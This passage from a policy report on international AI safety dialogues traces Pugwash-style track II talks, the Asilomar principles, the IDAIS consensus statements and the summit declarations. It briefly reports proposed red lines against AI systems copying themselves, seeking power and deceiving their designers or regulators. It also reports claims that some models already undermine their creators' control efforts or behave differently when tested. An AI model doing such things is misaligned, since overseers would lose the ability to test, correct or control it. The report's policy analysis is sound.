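Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. A public summary can add to this influence by naming policies the group supports and questions it wants studied further. However, the summary attracts less attention if the convener has promised to keep participants' names secret.

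### What participants can safely discuss

The warning that talk of powerful AI can make people keener to build it is based partly on reactions that Guest and colleagues, and people they knew, had repeatedly seen. They advise facilitators to spend little time on military uses, because discussing them encourages people to think about winning. Participants may also lose influence at home by meeting a rival's scientists, as happened to several people associated with Pugwash. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from the Pugwash conferences because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

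The hardest problem is deciding how much technical detail participants may discuss. Guest and colleagues doubt that dialogues spread much knowledge of how to build powerful AI, because researchers can already publish the ideas they want to share and will keep the others secret at a dialogue too. But an employer that fears leaks may refuse to let its staff attend.

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) look for subjects that avoid this problem. They distinguish between spreading knowledge of how to build a dangerous system and revealing how capable a country's systems already are. A participant can reveal capabilities without explaining any technology. For example, if an engineer mentions that their company has begun testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, listeners may infer that the models are getting good at it.

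Some safety methods also make a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely, but also makes the model better at following instructions, including those of a rival's army. The table gives examples of what Guest and Williams consider lower-risk, along with related details that could reveal too much.

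| Theme | Lower-risk discussion | Riskier detail |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | A sudden increase in one company's precautions |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | New institutions; limits nobody should cross | Results of experiments on unreleased models |
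| Keeping AI from reckless groups | When researchers should delay publication | How a company protects its model files from theft |
| Possible accidents and misuse | What published research implies | Faults found in a company's private systems |
| Safety methods | Making AI systems safe when they interact; detecting unusual behaviour | Methods that also make a model more capable |
| Testing models | How to govern tests; how to test whether a model could evade oversight | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |

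Most of these discussions are low-risk only if participants stick to public information. Guest and Williams admit that private evidence would often make the discussions more productive, and they do not say how much secrecy is worth giving up for safety. Even in a meeting limited to public information, participants can learn whether the other side's experts believe the published findings and would act on them.

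It is also unclear whether developers race harder when they know more about their rivals. Guest and Williams cite a mathematical model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a newer one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of finishing first. They consider national security a stronger reason for discretion than the fear of a faster race.

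### DeepMind's search for an investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to start a company in London to build a machine that could do anything a human brain could. Few investors were interested in AI, but Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, might be. He helped fund the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI and other technologies. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the summit in San Francisco that August. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) links their first meeting with Thiel to a party he gave for the speakers at his home.

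Hassabis has confirmed that he planned the encounter. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*. Hassabis, who had once been the world's second-best chess player under 14, knew that Thiel loved the game. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he talked to Thiel about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel and his investment firm later became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million).

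It is harder to tell how much the summit itself contributed. Metz and colleagues describe the party without mentioning the conference, and they credit the introduction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who already had a connection to the founders. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute that ran the summit, so the two accounts are compatible. But he might have introduced the founders to Thiel without the summit. The summit probably made the meeting easier to arrange, and may have made it happen sooner.

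About two years later, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund and secured a tour of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk explained his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Yudkowsky and Musk both feared advanced AI, yet Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first big investor and Musk gave it more money. Guest and colleagues would later warn conveners about this kind of harm.

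Contact between researchers from different countries can also have unexpected results. Yu Kai, who worked for the Chinese company Baidu, had made friendly contact with the Canadian-based scientist Geoffrey Hinton at a research conference. After Hinton and two students published a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton declined, but he realised from the offer how valuable they were and organised an auction, which the American company Google won with a bid of $44 million.

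### Puerto Rico, 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It invited leading AI developers from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics, to look for research that would make AI more beneficial and less dangerous. To encourage candour, it kept out the media and applied the Chatham House Rule, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Tallinn funded the conference. The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* says the organisers did not announce the conference until it was over, and lists Musk and all three DeepMind founders among the attendees.

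The conference led to an open letter that called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" and included a list of research priorities. Within a month, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had co-founded, connected the letter to the conference in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that sent much of its research staff to the conference, also noted that the letter appeared shortly afterwards. Together with the organiser's account, these statements are good evidence that the conference led to the letter.

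On 15 January, ten days after the conference ended, Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with money from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. The timing suggests that the conference helped, but it doesn't prove that Musk made his decision there. He had been warning about AI in public since 2014 and could have funded this research without going to Puerto Rico. The conference gave him a list of problems to pay for and an organisation ready to distribute the money. The institute used a similar format in 2017 at Asilomar, where participants drew up a set of principles for AI.

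Some of the guests became competitors after their weekend together. In August 2015, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended the first meeting of DeepMind's new ethics board, at SpaceX. By the end of the year, Musk had co-founded a rival, OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. In a passage reproduced in *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Hassabis's anger that the two had listened to the company's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". Metz and colleagues place the dinner that led to OpenAI in the same summer, so Musk may have wanted his own laboratory regardless of what he heard at the board meeting.

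The Chatham House Rule would not have protected DeepMind, because it lets participants use what they hear. A company that wants to stop a guest from acting on what they learn about its plans has to either make a legal agreement with the guest or not invite them.

### China's invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain's decision to invite China to the first government summit divided the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work with its allies. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had said in September 2023 that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the technology's leading nations. Sunak said a week before the summit that any serious strategy had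 to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

China sent a delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Wu and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, both spoke in the opening session. Wu said that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI. China then endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

The second day was for a smaller group. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) names Sunak, US vice-president Kamala Harris, the Italian prime minister and the president of the European Commission among those at the final closed session, along with company executives and a few civil-society groups. He names no Chinese participant. One question up for discussion was how best to engage other countries, including China. Cuéllar attended as head of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute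 that had helped the British government prepare, so he had a stake in the summit's reputation.

Cuéllar also writes that China signed a joint commitment to test advanced models before release. This seems to be a mistake, because the British government's statement on testing lists ten countries and the European Union but not China. China had endorsed the declaration, a separate and more general text.

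Britain compromised by inviting China to the public part of the summit but not to the talks where allies and companies discussed testing. The invitation clearly mattered for the declaration, which China would hardly have endorsed if it had been excluded. Testing is where rivals have most to gain from knowing what the others do, but inviting China to those talks might have made the companies and the American government less willing to speak, or to come at all.

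### Who is left out

Two days before the summit at Bletchley Park opened, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter to Sunak that it was a closed event dominated by large technology companies. They said that the people most affected by AI, such as workers whose employers use it to hire and fire, had too little say. The British government had invited some civil-society groups, but only a fraction of those that wanted to attend. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African governments that took part.

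An invitation doesn't help a person who can't get a visa or pay for the trip. Canada refused visas to many African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. Partly for this reason, the organisers of ICLR, another large AI conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, but the pandemic forced them to hold it online. A convener can pay travel costs for a small group, but a campaigner from a poor country who wants to follow the summit series has to fund a trip to a new destination each time. New Delhi was closer and cheaper to reach for many people in Asia, but attending the exhibition there didn't give them a say in the summit's declaration.

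Defenders of small meetings reply that people speak more frankly when few others are listening. The Pugwash organisers considered confidentiality essential to their success. A Chinese scientist is unlikely to criticise a Chinese laboratory's safety tests in front of reporters, and an OpenAI employee has similar reasons for discretion. Guest and colleagues accept this argument for unofficial dialogues, but they warn that secrecy can seriously weaken accountability and may do more harm than good when governments meet. This distinction is a good one because scientists at a private workshop can't bind anyone, so the public loses little by not hearing them. When ministers and executives settle what companies will promise, outsiders have a much stronger claim to attend, or at least to learn who argued for what.

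Leaving out researchers and campaigners may also reduce trust in a meeting. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 paper by four students at the Geneva Graduate Institute (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues), reports a survey of 17 people, including diplomats, officials, technical experts, academics and company staff. Respondents rated several groups from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness, willingness to share safety information, alignment with the public interest, interest in collaboration and initiative. Academic researchers had the highest average across the five qualities, at 3.67. Civil-society organisations came second, ahead of national governments, and companies came last, at 2.54.

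These scores reflect more than trust, and 17 people are too few to represent the field. Company staff were underrepresented, which may have lowered the companies' score. Ebner and colleagues point out that academics were equally scarce in the sample and rated their own group below its overall average, so self-praise does not fully explain the result. This is only partly reassuring, because each group contained just a handful of people. The students also struggled to recruit women and African experts, and many respondents skipped the open questions. The survey suggests that this small group was wary of companies, but the size of the gap is unreliable.

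In a separate set of questions about Latin America, a third of respondents rated the effectiveness of informal diplomacy 2 out of 5, and another 11% gave it the lowest score. These percentages would fit a group of only nine people. Respondents named lack of money and limited access to decision-makers as the main barriers for civil society. One interviewee was more positive, saying such talks "allow us to adjust details in regulation" that officials might otherwise have missed.

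Ebner and colleagues don't want conveners to exclude companies, which know far more about their models than anyone else. Some of the experts they consulted complained that companies usually send policy staff or diplomats to these meetings. Ebner and colleagues recommend inviting the engineers who build the models instead, but found no way to get companies to send them.

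## How scientists from rival countries agree on a joint statement

Scientists can't force governments or companies to act, so when they meet to discuss the risks of AI, they often write a joint statement and hope that others will adopt it. Somebody prepares a draft, the participants argue about the wording, and those who can accept the result sign it. How organisers handle these steps affects how much a reader can learn from the signatures.

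### Voting on principles at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, to see whether they shared a vision for AI. Its staff had read reports on AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They merged overlapping ideas into draft principles, surveyed the guests before they arrived, and revised the list heavily in response, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

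At the conference, small groups went through the revised list, improving some principles, adding several, and sometimes producing rival wordings of the same one. The institute then asked all the participants how much they supported each version. It kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported, so just over a tenth of the participants could block a principle.

Such a high threshold favours general wording. Under the fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), on avoiding races, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The principle does not specify the standards, who would check them, or what a team should do if a rival ignores them. In a stag hunt, it would give a developer little extra reason to expect its rival to be cautious.

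People could also support the same sentence for different reasons. The 19th principle, which begins "There being no consensus", advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the wording but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might arrive soon, and worried much more about job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, took the principle as a reason to prepare for the most capable AI possible. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, calling it "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity".

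Organisers can also adopt a statement without a vote. In April 2026, more than 100 experts discussed AI in nuclear and biological security at a conference at Asilomar. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states openly that the secretariat itself adopted the principles after these discussions. This is quicker, but readers cannot tell from the text how many of the experts agreed with the principles.

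### The first dialogue, 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meant to produce agreement between Chinese and Western scientists in particular. Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua.

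The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, gives this location and names the Ditchley Foundation as a partner. Gardels places the meeting at Bletchley Park, an understandable mistake because the statement came out on the eve of the government summit there. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October. The IDAIS website gives 31 October, which is the date of the press release.

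FAR.AI, an American non-profit that studies AI safety, organised and facilitated the discussions. One aim, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), was to inform talks between governments. The 19 signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to make developers register models above a certain level of capability, submit to independent audits and share their risk assessments. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

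The signatories also proposed "red lines", meaning limits that no AI system may cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. But the signatories did not say what the red lines should be.

The scientists published the statement in English and Chinese, and the two texts differ. In English, AI safety is a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. The Chinese phrase is looser and means a common interest of the whole world. In the English text, developers demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will stay within the red lines, while in the Chinese they do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. These differences are probably translators' choices, but they mean that scientists who signed different versions may not have made exactly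 the same promise.

### Red lines in Beijing

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, joined. The signatories also included Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

This time the group named five red lines. The table quotes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

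| Subject | What the signatories would forbid | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | A system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | How closely people must supervise an AI that helps to build its successor |
| Seeking power | Actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | How much influence is undue |
| Weapons | Help that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | How much more help than a textbook or search engine counts as substantial |
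| Cyberattacks | A system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | How large a loss is serious, and how much human direction is allowed |
| Deception | A system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it might cross the other lines | How to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test |

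The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system can do, even if it never does it. A model that could copy itself to another company's computers would already cross the line. This standard is strict, but it gives regulators a chance to act before an accident. The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because a test for dangerous abilities is unreliable if the model can hide them.

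The signatories also proposed barring countries from selling into global markets unless an international audit found that they met common standards. This was more demanding of governments than anything in the 2023 statement. It would give them a selfish reason to regulate, but it would also require the United States and China to let outsiders judge their laws.

On the second day the scientists took the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting does not commit an official to anything. The idea gained wider support outside the series. In September 2025, The Verge reported that more than 200 scientists, former leaders and others,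 including Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, had called for an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

### Venice: making the red lines usable

From 5 to 8 September 2024, the scientists met in Venice, in a building owned by the Berggruen Institute, which Gardels co-founded. The institute hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since FAR.AI helped set it up. New signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. The first day's discussion became the basis of the statement, and policymakers then joined the group to consider how to put it into effect.

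The main improvement on the Beijing statement was a procedure for applying the red lines. The signatories wanted warning thresholds set below each line. For example, if the red line for cyberattacks were the ability to shut down a power grid autonomously, the warning threshold might be the ability to complete half the steps of such an attack. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. If a model crossed it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the system is safe, and independent experts might have to approve it before training continued.

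The signatories also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, with plans for serious accidents, and they asked for research into ways for states to check each other's claims. Throughout the text, they asked states to cooperate on safety even while competing over what AI could do.

Two published versions of the statement differ. Gardels's version sets a target of spending a third of all AI research and development funding on independent safety research, while the copy in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has only "a significant fraction". Only the one-third target is specific enough for a journalist to hold a company to it. The IDAIS copy also defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, whereas Gardels's version calls for a transparent demonstration that the probability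 of harm is low.

### Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before the World AI Conference there. The Safe AI Forum held it with the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The signatories asked developers for proof of safety, including monitoring after release, and wanted red lines that outsiders could verify. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design, so developers would not have to add safeguards afterwards.

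These requests were mostly familiar. The new claim was that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had treated this mainly as a future risk, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out. Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety company whose head, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the group of China's 24 top party leaders. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the danger of losing control of AI, but the official accounts mention safety only in general terms.

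The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, turned to criminals and terrorists who use AI. The Safe AI Forum organised it with an AI governance group at Oxford University. The participants expected that, within a year, people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had had before. They wrote that frontier models could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. This means AI systems are much closer to crossing the Beijing red line on cyberattacks than they were in 2024.

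Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in both languages. The statement is the most practical of the series. If a model reached an agreed level of skill at cyberattacks, its developer would have to test it before release and possibly delay the release. The signatories wanted this rule in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Vetted defenders would get early access to the most capable models so that they could repair their systems first. For biology, the group asked governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and asked developers to research ways of removing dangerous material from the training data of models that anyone can download.

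The signatories assigned a particular responsibility to the United States and China. They asked each leading country to build its own capacity to test models. Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear terrorists with a biological weapon, so each can see the value of these measures without trusting the other much. The signatories did not repeat the calls for a new international body or for limits on market access. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) uses an official-sounding name for the text, but no government endorsed it.

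The organisers of the dialogues describe discussion followed by a consensus statement. Unlike the Future of Life Institute in 2017, they don't report how much support rival wordings received or how much a proposal needed to be included. A signature shows that someone accepted the final text, but readers can't tell which proposals the group weakened to reach agreement, or who declined to sign. For example, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not among the signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

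### Singapore's research agenda

On 26 April 2025, the Singapore government brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments to agree on which safety research mattered most. They came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The discussion started from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by Bengio. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes how the organisers combined the results into a text, published it on 8 May and left it open to further comments.

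The text divides research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how to measure what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers how to build systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Control covers how to monitor a system in use and stop it if it misbehaves. Work in one area can catch failures in another. If a company's tests miss a dangerous behavior, for instance, monitoring may still reveal it.

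The sequel, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out of a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI were lead writers. A steering committee of 14 oversaw the work, and staff from a Singapore government agency, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute ran the secretariat. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all as individuals. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and staff from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. No one from an American government body is listed.

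The contributors added a fourth area, societal resilience, to the new edition because misuse and accidents had increased. Societal resilience means preparing hospitals, power companies and other services for AI failures and attacks that are not prevented. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. For example, an agent should have only the access it needs, and a person should be able to interrupt it.

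Employees of rival companies helped write a detailed research agenda, even though most of those companies' heads never signed on to a red line. Casper and Mindermann explain this by arguing that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn helps everyone "at little to no competitive cost". For example, if a Chinese laboratory publishes a good test for deception, an American company can use it without giving up its lead. But if both countries agree to stop training models above a certain size, whoever is ahead may lose something, and each has to worry that the other will cheat.

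Agreeing on a list of topics requires fewer choices than agreeing on a limit. People who disagree about which danger is worst can each add their own subject to a list, while a limit needs a number, a date and someone to enforce it. The scientists also already work on similar problems. After the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities, Jack Clark noted in *Import AI 422* (2025) that its choice of risks and its findings resembled those of Western researchers. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has often argued for stricter controls on China's access to chips, so he has no obvious reason to flatter Chinese research.

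Agreeing on safety research is easier than agreeing on limits, but it also achieves less. Casper and Mindermann exclude sensitive intellectual property from their argument about shared interests, and some safety methods make models more useful as well as safer. They also write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. More research does not solve that problem, because companies need a reason to use the methods they already have. This brings back the question of limits and who enforces them.

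### What the signatures are worth

Conveners invite people who are likely to agree. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio regularly sign IDAIS statements, while LeCun, who considers fears of AI escaping human control exaggerated, signed none of the first four. At least six people signed all four, and employees of the Safe AI Forum sign too. Eight of the 14 members of Singapore's 2026 steering committee had already signed an IDAIS statement. The five statements and two research agendas are therefore much weaker evidence of a consensus among scientists than seven documents from independent groups would be.

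Few signatories can direct what a company does. No chief executive of an American frontier developer signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Bowman is a researcher at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese participants have included people with more authority, such as Zhang Peng in Beijing and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun, in Shanghai. Two months after Zhang signed, his company, Zhipu, became the only Chinese company among the first 16 to make safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The Beijing dialogue may have encouraged Zhipu to do so, but a company whose head is willing to sign one such text is also more likely to sign another.

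The Chinese signatories generally have closer ties to their government. Fu Ying was a senior diplomat. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Yao and the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan spoke at the first major public event of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. An official from the state planning commission said that institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) regard its creation as pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI.

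A Western professor can sign a statement that the White House dislikes, so the signature is good evidence of the professor's own opinion but weak evidence of American policy. A Chinese signature is harder to interpret. Someone who works for a state institute is unlikely to sign a text its leaders strongly oppose, so the signature suggests that Beijing at least tolerates the idea. But officials may tolerate a statement because it makes China look responsible, without planning to act on it.

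Gardels responds to the complaint that the signatories lack power. He argues that the people who build and sell AI have money and ambition, and that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to counter them. On this view, keeping company chiefs off the list is an advantage. The Safe AI Forum also takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Both points reasonably support the group's claim to be independent of companies, though some signatories work for or advise them. Neither point answers the objection that the conveners leave out scientists who disagree.

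The statements are useful in one way even if the signatories are neither representative nor powerful. A common argument against slowing AI development is that China does not take the dangers seriously. That argument is harder to make when China's best-known computer scientist has publicly signed a warning of existential risk. His signature makes the worry common knowledge among people who follow the subject, even if it gives neither government a reason to trust the other.

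### Where the wording turned up later

The most literal borrowing is from the 23 Asilomar principles, which California's legislature endorsed in a resolution in 2018. The text of a California resolution on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, copies them in full. A member introduced another resolution in June 2023. Its database entry, State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), gives the date of enactment as 30 November 2024, but that was the last day of the legislative session, so the resolution may have lapsed. The Asilomar wording reached an official text easily because it required so little of anyone, and neither resolution would oblige a developer to do anything.

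A more useful case is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI and released in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. These overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines, and the framework's two-step structure resembles that of the Venice statement, which two of the laboratory's researchers signed. The laboratory went well beyond repeating similar language by testing 18 models against the framework.

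The dialogues were probably one of several influences. Zhou Bowen had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing dialogue but before the one in Venice, and Western companies already had frameworks with similar thresholds. No published draft shows which source the laboratory used.

Chinese companies' own promises are vaguer than the Shanghai dialogue's statement. On 26 July 2025, the day after the dialogue ended, CAICT and its partners presented a new version of a set of voluntary commitments, and 22 companies had signed by then. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in international discussions of AI safety, but did not define those risks or adopt any red lines. Wei and Hu of CAICT had just signed the much stronger statement, which did include red lines, as participants in the dialogue. Secrss, a Chinese security news site, reported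 that CAICT planned to follow up on the companies' commitments with disclosure and testing.

Similar words can also mean different things. Opening the World AI Conference that week, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be a global public good that benefits all of humanity, according to Geopolitechs. The scientists in Venice had called AI safety a global public good. Li was talking mainly about giving more countries access to the technology, which could mean spreading powerful models faster.

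Chinese officials had talked about controlling AI before the dialogues began. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The scientists met at Ditchley Park three months later. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to competition with other countries. IDAIS may therefore not have influenced a later official text, even if that text mentions human control.

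The ITU report credits unofficial statements, including those from Ditchley Park and Beijing, with informing later negotiations between governments. Its only reference for this claim is a 2025 paper on promising topics for talks between the United States and China. The paper's first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

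## How governments negotiate summit declarations

Officials bargain for weeks over the wording of a summit declaration, even though it is not binding. Unlike the scientists who sign IDAIS statements, governments have the power to do what they write, and campaigners, companies and other governments can later quote their words back at them.

### From draft to endorsement

The host government writes a draft and sends it to the governments it has invited. Their officials ask for changes, and the host circulates revised versions until most of the governments can accept the text. The text is usually almost finished by the time presidents and ministers arrive.

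These negotiations are private, but the European Union publishes some records of how it approves a declaration. The European Commission can endorse one for the Union only after the member states approve the text. For the Paris summit, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the member states began voting in writing on 5 February 2025, extended the deadline twice and finished the next evening, four days before the summit opened. All voted in favour, but Italy said it needed more details before deciding whether to join the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" announced in the text. A government can therefore endorse a declaration without committing to every project it announces.

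At least one sentence changed after the EU's vote. In the draft circulated on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments wrote that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This referred to seven months of meetings between 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil-society organisations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes the group's aim as finding points of consensus from which to draw such a map. In the final version of the summit declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, governments only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other forums. A plausible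 reason is that at least half of the 58 countries that signed had not been in the group, so they could not easily claim to have worked on its map.

In diplomatic language, to "take note" of something means to acknowledge it without approving it. Governments "take note" six times in the New Delhi declaration and use the word "voluntary" ten times. At Bletchley Park, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most advanced models. Countries that want strict rules and countries that want none can both accept this wording, because it leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

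The EU's papers also show that the New Delhi text was almost settled by 10 February 2026. In mid-January, the Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) notified member states that the Commission planned to join the discussions. By 10 February they had a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which still called the endorsing countries A, B and C. The approval was on their ambassadors' agenda for 18 February as the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The final declaration differs from the 10 February draft only in the list of endorsers and a few corrections of grammar and spelling.

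India postponed publishing the summit declaration by a day, from 20 to 21 February, to collect more endorsements. "We are just trying to maximise the number," the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 endorsements and hoped for more than 80. The public still had not seen the text, although the European Commission's press release *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) had already quoted a line from it.

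A host that measures success by the number of endorsements has a reason to keep the text vague, because any government can threaten to withhold its endorsement over a sentence it dislikes. Joining late is simple because the text is already settled. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the New Delhi declaration within days of its publication.

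The declaration sometimes settles who will host next. According to Cuéllar, South Korea and France had agreed to host the second and third summits by the time the Bletchley Park summit ended. The leaders in Seoul wrote that they looked forward to meeting in France. The Paris signatories looked forward to several events, including the AI conference in Shanghai and a summit in Kigali, but did not mention India's summit. The New Delhi text has no reference to Geneva either. The next host takes over the summit's name and audience but can drop the previous host's plans.

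### What the four texts contain

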